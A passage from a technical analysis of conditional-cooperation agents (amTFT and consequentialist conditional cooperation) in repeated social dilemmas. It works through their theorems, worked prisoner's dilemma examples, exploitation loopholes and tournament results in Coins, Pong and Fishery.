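| Two punishment rounds left | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| One punishment round left | 27 | 28 |

The proof shows that setting α above 1, as the paper requires, is not always enough. With δ = 0.6, which satisfies the theorem's condition, and α = 1.2, the rule gives *k* = 2, because two rounds of mutual defection reduce the partner's payoff by 3.2, more than the required 2.4. But the punishment starts one step after the defection, so its discounted value is 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92, less than the 2 that the partner gained by defecting. A partner that defects at every opportunity earns a discounted total of about 7.6, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. An α of at least 1/δ, here about 1.67, raises *k* to 3 and makes cooperation the better choice. At δ = 0.9, α only needs to be at least about 1.11, so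 designers who use discount factors close to 1 are unlikely to notice the difference.

### A partner that never stops defecting

The theorem is about the partner's payoff and sets no limit on what the agent loses. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, amTFT with *k* = 2 cooperates once, defects twice, and repeats. The partner earns 5, 1 and 1 in each cycle, an average of 7/3 per round, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. The agent earns 0, 1 and 1, an average of 2/3, but would have earned 1 per round by always defecting.

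The agent loses a point every three rounds for as long as the game lasts. Over 100 rounds the two strategies, as worked out from their rules, compare as follows:

| Agent | Against a constant defector | Partner's total | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 104 | −1 | 196 |
| amTFT, *k* = 2 | 66 | 236 | −34 | 64 |

After 1,000 rounds, tit-for-tat is still only 1 point behind what a constant defector would have scored in its place, while amTFT is 334 points behind. amTFT's shortfall from the security level and the partner's lead are both unbounded. Of the four meanings of "not exploitable", the theorem establishes only that a partner does not gain by cheating. Discounting makes this problem hard to see, because a discounted sum of bounded per-round losses is always finite. At δ = 0.9, amTFT's discounted loss is about 3.7 points, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat.

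amTFT forgives without waiting for the partner to cooperate, because defection during a punishment phase doesn't show that the partner intends to cheat again. In the theorem, even a perfectly rational partner defects throughout that phase, since cooperating would earn it nothing. The agent can find out whether the partner will cheat again only by cooperating once more.

The remedy that Lerer and Peysakhovich propose for repeated exploitation is to raise α. A larger α lengthens the punishment, so the agent exposes itself less often. With a punishment of *k* rounds, a constant defector averages (5 + *k*)/(1 + *k*) and the agent averages *k*/(1 + *k*). With δ = 0.9, this gives:

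| α | *k* | Constant defector's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 22 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| 9.9 | 44 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

The table cannot extend to much larger values of α. Even permanent mutual defection reduces the partner's discounted payoff by only 2/(1 − δ), or 20 points at δ = 0.9. The rule requires a loss greater than 2α, so no punishment satisfies it once α reaches 10. In general, α must be below 1/(1 − δ). The proof also requires α to be at least 1/δ. A value of α that meets both requirements exists exactly when δ is above 1/2, which is the theorem's condition on δ.

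Every fixed α below the upper limit gives a finite *k*, and the agent's total loss keeps growing, only more slowly. Lengthening the punishment after each new defection would help more. If punishments lasted 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, a constant defector would catch the agent cooperating 9 times in 1,000 rounds instead of 334. The loss per round would shrink toward zero, but the total would still have no bound. To bound the total, the agent would eventually have to stop forgiving, as grim trigger does after one defection. It would then be much less useful with a partner that occasionally defects by accident.

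### Harm that gains the partner nothing

Debit measures the partner's gain, which can be far smaller than the agent's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who defects against a cooperating agent gains 2, and the agent loses 3. In Coins, a player who steals a coin gains 1, and the other player loses 2. The ratio of loss to gain is moderate and roughly constant in both games, so a rule based on the partner's gain also tracks the agent's losses.

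The definition of a social dilemma does not ensure this. For example, the partner in the prisoner's dilemma could have a third action, "harm", which gives the agent −10 and the partner 3 if the agent cooperates, and gives the agent 1 and the partner 0 if the agent defects. All of the theorem's premises still hold for δ above 1/2. Mutual cooperation still gives the highest total, defecting is still the partner's best reply to a defecting agent, and the largest debit is still 2.

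The debit of harm is 3 − 3 = 0, so amTFT never punishes it. Raising α makes no difference, because it multiplies a debit of zero. A partner that chooses harm in every round earns 300 points over 100 rounds, the same as it would earn by cooperating. The agent ends up with −1,000 points, although it could have secured 100 by always defecting.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the partner gains nothing by choosing harm and cooperating remains one of its best choices. But harm is equally good for the partner, so even a learner that is not spiteful and maximizes only its own reward might settle on either by chance. amTFT punishes harm only when the partner profits from it. If harm gave the partner a reward of 3.1 instead of 3, the debit would be 0.1, the agent would respond with a round of defection, and a rational partner would avoid the action.

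The gap exists because amTFT, by design, checks only whether the partner did better than it should have. An agent that also tracked its own reward would have reacted to the −10 immediately.

### From the theorem to the working agent

Unlike the agent in the theorem, the one that Lerer and Peysakhovich tested uses neural networks instead of exact policies and has to estimate debits. Small errors would constantly set off punishments if it responded to each positive debit, so it keeps a running tally of debits. When the tally exceeds a threshold τ, the agent starts a punishment phase and then resets the tally to zero.

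A threshold lets the partner cheat a little even if every debit is exact. In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 5, each defection adds 2 to the tally, so the agent doesn't respond to the first two. With δ = 0.9, a partner that defects twice and then cooperates forever gets a discounted total of 33.8, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. The theorem's conclusion therefore no longer strictly holds, because the partner can gain by cheating. Under this plan, the partner gains only as much as the threshold allows, and does so only once.

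The length of the punishment is less clear, because the paper's text bases it on the current debit while its pseudocode bases it on the threshold. The difference matters in the same example, where α is 1.5 and the partner defects whenever the agent cooperates. The partner's third defection brings the tally to 6 and triggers a punishment.

If the agent scales the punishment to the current debit of 2, it defects for two rounds. The partner then earns 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 in each cycle, an average of 3.4. Constant defection therefore beats cooperation, which removes the incentive the theorem was meant to establish. If the agent instead scales the punishment to the threshold, it must inflict a loss above 7.5 and defects for five rounds, which lowers the partner's average to 2.5. Implementations of amTFT with a threshold should follow the pseudocode or scale the punishment to the whole tally.

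Because of these differences, the theorem does not apply directly to the agent in the experiments. It explains why the design could work, but whether a particular trained agent does work has to be tested. The original evidence comes from a tournament that Lerer and Peysakhovich ran in 2017.

### The 2017 tournament

The tournament paired amTFT, the pure cooperative policy and the pure defecting policy with one another in Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma. In Coins the scores were as follows (those for the defecting policy follow from its average payoffs):

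| Coins | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Defecting policy | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

amTFT kept most of the benefit of cooperation and removed most of the risk. The incentive also changed direction: constant defection paid against the pure cooperator but not against amTFT.

The SelfMatch score of amTFT is 5 points lower than the pure cooperator's because amTFT's debits are approximate. Two agents with exact debits would never punish each other and would score as well as two pure cooperators, so some of the punishments in these games were probably mistakes.

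The Safety score of −16 comes from games of one fixed length. Because amTFT returns to cooperation after every punishment, it should lose more to a persistent defector in longer games, so −16 is not the most it can lose in Coins. The tournament results don't separate what the agent lost before its tally first reached the threshold from what it lost by forgiving repeatedly, and only the second loss keeps growing as the game goes on.

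The paper's results for Pong are inconsistent. Its main results give amTFT a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5, but the payoffs in its appendix imply −4 and 0. Both sets are far better than the pure cooperator's −19 and −14, so amTFT clearly reduced the losses to a defector in Pong as well. But only the main results show that a partner has an incentive to cooperate, which is the claim that matters most for the theorem. The evidence for a positive incentive is therefore solid in Coins but uncertain in Pong.

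In neither game did the tournament include a partner that cheats just little enough to stay under the threshold.

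## A guarantee that uses only the agent's own reward

amTFT must see every action its partner takes and estimate how much the partner gained by it. Consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) needs neither. During play the agent looks only at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while that average is above a threshold and defects while it is below, although training the cooperative policy still takes the partner's rewards. By contrast, the agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* has to observe its partner's actions.

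Because a CCC agent uses its own reward to decide when to defect, it responds to the "harm" action, which amTFT never punishes. Against a partner that always chose harm in a 100-round game, a CCC agent would cooperate once, losing 10 points, and then defect for the remaining 99 rounds, earning 1 point in each. It would finish with 89 points, compared with −1,000 for amTFT.

Economists had studied a similar idea decades earlier. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) considers an employer who sees whether each task succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The employer adds up the results over a fixed period and, if the total is too low, starts a penalty phase before the next review period begins. Radner proved that if both sides are patient enough, such reviews can support an equilibrium with nearly efficient payoffs. CCC has no review periods and averages rewards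 over the whole game, so old rewards always count.

### The threshold

Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold at

$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's long-run average reward per step when both players follow their cooperative policies, and $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. The designer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to make the agent more or less lenient. This α is unrelated to the α in amTFT. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two averages are 3 and 0, so α = 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85.

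The agent cooperates in the first round, before it has any rewards to average. If its partner always defects, the average is 0 after that round and never rises above 1, so the agent defects for the rest of the game. Over 100 rounds it earns 99 points, the same as tit-for-tat, while amTFT earns 66.

The rule also ensures that in this game, CCC's total reward never falls more than 1 point below the security level times the number of rounds, whatever the partner does. The agent earns at least the security level of 1 whenever it defects, and after the first round it cooperates only when its average is above 2.85.

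### Reward ergodicity

Average reward over the whole game is a fair test of the partner only if early play does not determine what the players can earn later. The theorem about CCC therefore assumes that the game is reward-ergodic, meaning that for any pair of policies, each player's average reward converges with probability 1 to a value that does not depend on the starting state. This holds if every pair of policies eventually leads into a single set of states and then keeps returning to all of them, which is called the unichain condition.

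Games with irreversible accidents can violate the assumption that an agent's long-run average reward under a fixed policy doesn't depend on its starting state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a shortcut through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each such trip that someone destroys it. Under a policy of always taking the safe route, a robot that starts out working can keep earning forever, while one that starts out destroyed earns nothing.

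A constructed variant of the prisoner's dilemma shows how this affects CCC. Suppose a mistake in the first round permanently halves all later payoffs, so that mutual cooperation gives 1.5 each. The agent's average falls below the threshold of 2.85 even though its partner cooperates in every round, so the agent starts to defect. Defecting earns it 2.5 per round, which is still below the threshold, and it therefore defects forever. If the mistake had doubled the payoffs instead, mutual cooperation would give 6 each, and the partner could defect in about half of all rounds without pulling the agent's average below 2.85.

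For cases like this, in which an unknown factor multiplies both players' rewards, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that the agent compare its own reward with its partner's, for example by taking the ratio of the two. The agent would then need to see its partner's reward. amTFT does not need ergodicity, because it evaluates each action by its expected consequences from the current state.

### The theorem

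The theorem makes four more assumptions:

- The game is a social dilemma, so a player whose partner follows the cooperative policy could earn more by not following it.
- The cooperative policies are exchangeable, as in the theorem about amTFT.
- The two defecting policies form an equilibrium, and both players earn less in it than they do by cooperating.
- If the partner cooperates throughout, an agent that mixes its cooperative and defecting policies earns at least as much as one that always cooperates.

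Rewards must also have an upper and a lower limit. Under these conditions, Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two statements about long-run averages:

1. **Cooperation Wins.** If the partner follows its cooperative policy, both players' averages approach what they would earn if both always cooperated.
2. **Defecting Doesn't Pay.** If the partner's policy leaves the agent with a long-run average below τ, the partner's own average is at most its mutual-defection payoff, which is less than it would earn by cooperating.

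The assumption about mixing policies is the least natural of the four. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a room in which a player cooperates by walking to the left side and defects by walking to the right. A player that keeps switching between the two may stay in the middle and earn nothing. They address this with two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation. The agent then follows each policy for longer, so the assumption only has to hold for mixtures of long stretches.

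The stretches also get longer as the game goes on, because each new round changes the average less. In the prisoner's dilemma with thresholds of 2.85 and 2.94, an agent that starts to defect after 1,000 rounds needs at least 44 rounds to get back above the higher threshold, even if it earns 5 points every round. After 10,000 rounds, it needs at least 437.

#### Why cooperation wins

If the partner always cooperates, the assumption about mixtures implies that the agent averages at least $\rho_{CC}$ in the long run, however often it switches between its two policies. Since τ is lower than $\rho_{CC}$, the probability that the agent's total reward exceeds τ times the number of steps by any fixed margin approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

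The agent then has to stay above the threshold. If both players cooperate from some point on, ergodicity ensures that after $t_0$ steps, the average over those steps will very probably stay above τ. Only a bad run within the first $t_0$ steps could make the agent defect again. Since rewards are bounded, such a run can lower the average by only a limited amount, which a large enough margin offsets. The agent therefore defects only a finite number of times, which does not affect a long-run average.

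The published proof uses a margin of $t_0$ times the largest possible reward, which is slightly too small because the total the agent needs also changes during those $t_0$ steps. Doubling the margin fixes this, and the rest of the proof still holds.

The same reasoning works if the partner starts cooperating late, but the partner may have to make up for its earlier defections. Suppose it defects for 10 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, leaving the agent with 9 points, and then cooperates. The agent keeps defecting until its average exceeds 2.85, which takes 10 more rounds at 5 points each, while the partner earns nothing. If the partner had defected for 100 rounds, it would take 87 such rounds. Peysakhovich and Lerer call giving the agent this extra payoff "giving flowers to apologize".

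An apology of any finite length does not lower the partner's long-run average payoff, but it can matter to a partner that discounts the future. With δ = 0.9, apologizing for 10 rounds and then cooperating forever is worth about 10.5 points, slightly more than the 10 from continued mutual defection. After 12 rounds of defection, the agent requires an apology of 11 rounds, which reduces the value to 9.4, so the partner would rather keep defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that the best policy is the same with and without discounting if δ is close enough to 1, but 0.9 is not close enough in this example.

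#### Why defecting doesn't pay

The proof of the other statement is shorter. If the agent's average settles below τ, then after some step it stays below τ and the agent only defects. Since the defecting policies form an equilibrium, the partner cannot average more than its mutual-defection payoff against an agent that always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is 1 point per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

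The argument holds only if the agent's average reward settles below the threshold τ, so it does not cover a partner that defects but keeps that average above τ.

### Defecting just within the threshold

In the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 2.85, suppose the partner cooperates in the first 20 rounds and then defects in rounds 21, 41, 61 and so on. After its first defection, the agent has 60 points from 21 rounds, an average of 2.857. The average gets closer to 2.85 with every defection but never reaches it, so the agent cooperates in every round. The rule gives these totals over 1,000 rounds:

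| Partner's plan | Partner's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Defect every 20th round from round 21 | 3,098 | 2,853 |
| Always defect | 1,004 | 999 |

The theorem correctly ranks full cooperation above full defection, but neither is the partner's best response, because occasional defection earns it more, about 3.10 per round.

The general result follows from the payoffs. If the partner defects in a fraction *x* of rounds and the agent always cooperates, the agent averages 3(1 − *x*), which stays above τ = 3 − 3α as long as *x* is less than α. The partner averages 3(1 − *x*) + 5*x* = 3 + 2*x*. If the partner keeps *x* just below α, it gains almost 2α per round compared with full cooperation, and the agent loses almost 3α.

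No partner can average more than 3 + 2α in the long run. In each of the four possible outcomes, twice the agent's payoff plus three times the partner's is at most 15. The same bound holds for their averages, so when the agent averages at least 3 − 3α, the partner averages at most 3 + 2α. If the partner pushes the agent's average below that threshold, the agent defects until the average recovers. The partner earns at most 1 per round during that time, which lowers its average. Cooperation is therefore within 2α of the best response. The published theorem does not state this quantitative guarantee.

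In a Markov game, the partner's gain depends on how much each defection earns it and how much the agent loses. Based on scores from the 2017 Coins tournament, a partner that defected 5% of the time, in long stretches, would gain roughly 2 points per game, and the agent would lose roughly 6. A policy designed to exploit the agent might gain more for the same damage.

amTFT also lets its partner get away with some cheating, but in the earlier example the partner had only two free defections before it had to cooperate. With CCC, the allowance grows with the length of the game, and a partner might even save it up and spend it all at once.

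A smaller α reduces the allowance but cannot remove it. With α = 0 the threshold would be 3, and an agent that cooperates only while its average is above 3 would start to defect after the first round of mutual cooperation. Some slack is also needed when rewards are random, since bad luck can lower the agent's average.

A margin that shrinks over time would be better in principle. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study players who agree to choose their actions at random in certain proportions. Each player tests whether the other's observed actions fit those proportions, and punishes forever once there is enough evidence that they do not. With one of their tests, the expected time to detect any steady deviation that affects payoffs is finite, though longer for smaller deviations.

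The same idea could work for CCC. If α shrank toward zero during the game, the bound of 3 + 2α would approach 3, and a partner could no longer gain anything on average in the long run. With random rewards, α would have to shrink slowly enough that ordinary bad luck did not make the agent defect. The equilibrium guarantee for the steady-deviation test of Capitaine and colleagues does not cover partners that vary their behavior over time. They handle such partners with a separate test on successive batches of rounds, but this test has no overall limit on false punishments.

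### Partners that set out to do harm

The theorem gives the agent good protection against a partner that wants to earn as much as possible. Such a partner would not let the agent's average reward settle below τ, because the partner would then earn at most its mutual-defection payoff instead of the cooperative payoff it could have had.

CCC has no general guarantee against hostile partners because its fallback is an equilibrium policy, which is a best response only to a partner that also plays its part of the equilibrium. The fallback need not secure the maximin value.

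To see the difference in a social dilemma, suppose the agent in the prisoner's dilemma can also withdraw and the partner can also sabotage. The payoffs of this constructed game, with the agent's first, are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −10, 0 |
| **Agent withdraws** | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

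Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the theorem's assumptions all hold. The agent can guarantee itself 0.5 per round, its security level, by withdrawing. But CCC falls back on defecting, so against a partner that always sabotages, it earns 0 in the first round and −10 in every later one. After 100 rounds it has −990 points, when it could have had 50 by withdrawing every round.

The saboteur gives up 1 point per round to do this damage. In other games, a partner can hurt an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy at no cost to itself. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, discuss such a game, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi:

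| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays X** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent plays Y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the agent plays X with probability 4/5 and expects 1.5 points. If the partner always plays Y instead of its own equilibrium strategy, the agent expects only 0.4. The partner expects 1.6 either way, so it has no reason to avoid Y. The agent could have guaranteed itself 1.5 by playing X with probability 1/4. Harsanyi's game is not a social dilemma, but the same could happen in the part of a larger game where both players defect.

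For this reason, Tennenholtz (2011) argues in *Competitive Safety Analysis* that designers should prefer strategies with a guaranteed payoff, especially where other programs may fail or act irrationally. He proved that in a broad class of two-player, two-action games, including Harsanyi's, a player can guarantee as much as it would expect in an equilibrium. In several of his examples, as in Harsanyi's game, the strategy that guarantees this payoff is not the equilibrium strategy.

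It would be natural, then, to replace CCC's defecting policy with a maximin policy. But the theorem relies on the fallback in two ways, and a maximin policy can fail in either:

- The fallback has to limit what the partner earns. If the agent plays its maximin strategy in Harsanyi's game, the partner can get 3.25 by always playing X, about twice its equilibrium payoff.
- The fallback has to let the agent's average recover when the partner cooperates again. In the game with sabotage, an agent that withdraws gets 0.5 per round whatever the partner does. Its average could never climb back to 2.85, so a single lapse would end cooperation forever.

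A designer who expects hostile partners could have the agent use the maximin policy only when its total is more than 1 point below its security level times the number of rounds. In the game with sabotage, this agent would keep defecting against an ordinary defector, because its total would never fall more than half a point below that benchmark. Against a constant saboteur, it would lose 10 points once and then withdraw for good. Neither of the published statements covers such an agent, so any guarantee for it would need its own proof.

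### Fishery and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a game called Fishery in which amTFT could not work, because the players cannot see each other's actions. They live on opposite sides of a lake, each on a 5 × 5 grid. Young fish appear at random on either side, swim across and become mature. A young fish is worth 1 point to the player who catches it and a mature fish is worth 3. To cooperate, a player lets young fish swim across, giving up 1 point per fish so that its partner can earn 3. The partner sees only how many fish arrive.

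Players trained only on their own reward tried to catch everything, while players trained on the sum of rewards left the young fish alone. The cooperative players were harder to train. Methods that estimate the value of each situation failed, probably because a player sees the same empty water whether it has just eaten a young fish or let it go. Training them required a method that adjusts the policy directly.

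They trained 50 pairs of players under each reward scheme, built CCC agents from them, and matched randomly drawn players in games of 1,000 steps. The CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors, and a partner earned more by always cooperating than by always defecting. This is good evidence that an agent can tell a full defector from a cooperator using only its own catch. The tournament did not include a partner that takes a young fish only now and then, which is how a player would exploit the slack in the threshold.

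In the ordinary Pong Player's Dilemma, where both agents can see everything, CCC can be compared directly with amTFT. Peysakhovich and Lerer used 18 pairs of players from the earlier amTFT experiments and obtained these scores:

| Pong Player's Dilemma | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Defecting policy | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
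| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures, but the comparison used a single set of trained players. CCC lost a quarter as much to a defector as the pure cooperator did, and its partner got more reward from full cooperation than from full defection.

The results also help resolve the inconsistent figures for amTFT in the 2017 tournament, where its IncentC in Pong was either 2.5 or 0. The new value of 2.6 supports the higher figure. amTFT's new Safety value of −5.2 is closer to the −4 implied by the earlier appendix than to the −1 in the earlier main results. amTFT therefore probably discourages constant defection in Pong, but loses more to a defector than the earlier main results suggested.

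CCC also takes much less computation than amTFT. To judge an action, amTFT needs either an accurate Q function, which is hard to train, or many simulated continuations of the game. CCC compares one running total with a threshold that the designer can compute in advance. In Coins, too, it was about as effective as the agents that evaluate individual actions. All these games had fairly predictable rewards, but CCC lost its advantage in the version of Pong with random penalties.

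## Cooperation between copies of the same agent

The theorems about amTFT and CCC concern a partner's payoff. The claim that two copies of an agent earn about as much as two constant cooperators is a separate one, and it holds under three conditions:

- Both copies start by cooperating.
- Neither defects by accident or reacts to a defection that did not happen. For CCC, this means that neither copy's average reward drops to the threshold.
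- Their cooperative policies fit together, so that two cooperating players really do get the highest total reward.

If both copies cooperate in one round, neither has a reason to stop, so both cooperate in the next round and, by induction, in every later one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each copy then earns 3 per round.

### Exact copies and agents trained separately

An amTFT agent stores cooperative policies for both players because it needs the partner's policy to compute debits. When two exact copies play each other, each uses one policy from a pair that was trained together, so the policies are compatible. Two agents that different companies trained by the same method use policies from separately trained pairs, so for them the third condition depends on the theorems' premise that cooperative policies are exchangeable.

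*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example where this fails. Robots that train together learn, at random, to avoid each other by swerving left or by swerving right. Either convention works, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposed a training method for agents that must coordinate immediately with a stranger, but *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still starts from the observation that agents may fail to cooperate when their training differs only in the random seed.

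Conditional cooperators can also mistake a harmless difference for a defection. In the 2017 tournament, Lerer and Peysakhovich included a version of grim trigger that defected forever once its partner took any action other than the one its own cooperative policy prescribed. Two such agents should in theory cooperate forever, but they scored 2 in Coins and −7 in Pong, the same as two constant defectors. Against the pure cooperative policy in Coins, grim trigger scored 109 and its partner −56, so it was in effect punishing a cooperator for the whole game. amTFT avoids this mistake because it assigns a debit of zero to a different but equally good route to a coin.

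Stastny and colleagues tested pairs of amTFT agents in their version of Coins, which has two conflicting standards of fairness. They scored each pair from 0, a breakdown of cooperation, to 1, the best result by at least one of the standards. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 if both maximized the total reward and 0.95 if both also valued equality. A mixed pair scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent played which role, probably because the two standards clash only when each agent's standard favors that agent.

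The results for agents with the same goal look somewhat better than they should. In the simpler matrix game with the same conflict, Stastny and colleagues discarded some training runs that were supposed to maximize the total reward but settled on the more equal outcome instead. A developer who trained only one agent might not notice that it had learned the other convention.

### One false alarm between two amTFT agents

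Suppose that two exact copies of amTFT, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and α = 1.5, so that each punishes a defection for two rounds. They have been cooperating when A wrongly detects a defection by B. Lerer and Peysakhovich do not trace this case, but their rule, without a threshold, leads to the following sequence:

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects (punishment, round 1 of 2) | Cooperates, detects a defection | 5, 0 |
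| 2 | Defects (punishment, round 2 of 2) | Defects (punishment, round 1 of 2) | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates, detects a defection | Defects (punishment, round 2 of 2) | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects (punishment, round 1 of 2) | Cooperates, detects a defection | 5, 0 |

Round 4 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Each copy earns 6 points every three rounds, an average of 2 per round instead of 3.

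This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best response of a partner that knows when A is punishing. Such a partner would defect in rounds 1 and 2 and cooperate from round 3 on, so the false alarm would lead to only two rounds of mutual defection. B doesn't know that A is punishing it, so it both starts and stops defecting one round too late. From round 1 on, B's discounted total is about 18.3, compared with 26.2 for a partner that knows. amTFT is therefore not a best response to amTFT once a punishment has begun.

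The cycle can also occur without an error, if one copy starts in a punishment phase and the other starts by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that agents which start in a punishment phase eventually return to the cooperative phase. Here each copy returns every third round, but the two never return at the same time.

A second false alarm cannot end the cycle, because whenever one copy is watching for defections, the other is already defecting. The copies resume cooperating only if one of them misses the last round of the other's punishment.

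Longer punishments protect amTFT better against a constant defector but make this failure worse. With a punishment of *k* rounds, each copy averages (*k* + 4)/(*k* + 1) in the cycle, which is 2 for *k* = 2, about 1.4 for *k* = 7 and about 1.1 for *k* = 22.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a threshold does not let B overlook A's punishment if the agents follow the published pseudocode, which makes a punishment cost the partner more than ατ. Each round of punishment costs the partner at most 2 points, so for a punishment of *k* rounds, 2*k* must be greater than ατ, and therefore greater than τ. But each of A's defections also adds 2 to B's tally. The whole punishment would add 2*k*, so B always reaches its threshold and retaliates. With τ = 5 and punishments of five rounds, the copies fall into an eight-round cycle and average 2.125. If the agents instead scale punishments to the latest debit, A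 defects only twice and B does not retaliate the first time, but a constant defector then earns more than a cooperator.

#### Getting back in step

Research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma offers some remedies. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a strategy called TFT-ATFT, which normally plays tit-for-tat but temporarily does the opposite after its own accidental defection. Two players who use it go through the same three pairs of moves as A and B in the table, then return to cooperation because the player who defected by accident does not answer the other's retaliation with another defection. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this kind of behavior contrition, and finds that a contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation especially quickly with partners that have also adapted to errors.

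Contrition works only if the player that made the mistake knows it did. After a false alarm, A has no reason to think its punishment of B was unjustified. amTFT could instead ignore whatever its partner does in the first round after each punishment. A would then overlook B's defection in round 3, and both would cooperate in round 4.

A cheat could exploit this free round by defecting once, waiting out a two-round punishment, defecting again in the free round and then cooperating. Its discounted total would be 30.04, just above the 30 it would earn by cooperating throughout. Three rounds of punishment would lower that total to 28.4 and so deter it again. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, and nobody appears to have tested such an agent in Coins or Pong.

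### Why a pair of tit-for-tat players is not in equilibrium

Until somebody makes a mistake, a pair of tit-for-tat players is in equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3, as Garrido-Merchán also finds. Lerer and Peysakhovich's remark that the pair is not in equilibrium is right about what happens after a mistake. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if each remains a best response to the other after every possible history, including histories that contain errors. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two tit-for-tat players meet this standard only if the payoffs and the discount factors stand in one exact relation. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, they never do:

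- Before any mistake, cooperating beats defecting only if δ is at least 2/3.
- After the partner slips, retaliating beats letting it pass only if δ is at most 2/3.
- After both have defected, continuing to defect is best only if δ is at most 1/4.

Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general result about strategies that respond only to the other player's past actions. If at least one of the two players uses such a strategy, the only pair that stays subgame perfect when the discount factor changes slightly is constant mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, amTFT with a fixed punishment length is such a strategy, because only the partner's moves determine when it punishes. For a cooperative pair to stay subgame perfect under these changes, both players' strategies must also depend on their own past actions, as TFT-ATFT does.

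### Two CCC agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved their "Cooperation Wins" result only for a partner that always follows its cooperative policy. A copy of a CCC agent may not always follow that policy, because it cooperates only while its average reward is above the threshold.

In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 2.85, one accidental defection in the first round ends cooperation permanently. If B is the copy that defects, A has 0 points and B has 5, so in the second round A defects and B cooperates. Each then has 5 points, an average of 2.5 per round. Both averages are below the threshold, so both copies defect and earn 1 point per round from then on. Their averages fall toward 1 and never return to 2.85.

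The effect of a single slip depends on when it happens. (The paper does not discuss this case, but the cutoffs follow from its rule.)

| Round of the slip | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One retaliation, then permanent mutual defection |
| 6 to 20 | One retaliation, then permanent cooperation |
| 21 or later | No reaction |

The permanent breakdown is consistent with the theorem's other statement, "Defecting Doesn't Pay". Each copy leaves the other's average below the threshold, and each earns the mutual-defection payoff. An apology would restore cooperation, but a CCC agent never apologizes while its own average is below the threshold, so both copies keep defecting indefinitely.

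Part of the proof also applies to copies. If both are far enough above the threshold, they will very likely cooperate from then on, so defection is mainly a risk in the early rounds. The working version of CCC reduces this risk in games with random rewards by simulating many games between two cooperators. In the Fishery example, it bases the threshold at each step on the 10th percentile of their total rewards, so ordinary bad luck rarely triggers defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, every simulated game gives exactly 3 points per round, so using the percentile adds no margin and the cutoffs in the table stay almost the same.

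### Measured self-play scores

The tournament scores for copies look much better than these traces. They can be read as the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the copies kept, with two constant defectors at 0% and two pure cooperators at 100%. Two amTFT agents kept about 92% in Coins and between 73% and 83% in Pong, while two CCC agents kept all of it in Pong. The three-round cycle in the prisoner's dilemma would leave 50%, so amTFT agents in Coins did not spend most of the game in such a cycle. One possible reason is that coins appear only now and then and half are the player's own color, so a short punishment may end before the punisher has stolen anything.

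Two amTFT agents still seem to retaliate against each other in Coins. Two pure cooperators had a combined score of 136, compared with 134 when amTFT played a pure cooperator, which never retaliates, and 126 when it played another amTFT agent. False alarms by one agent thus lowered the combined score by about 2 points, but two such agents lowered it by 10, more than twice as much. The rounded scores for Pong show no such difference.

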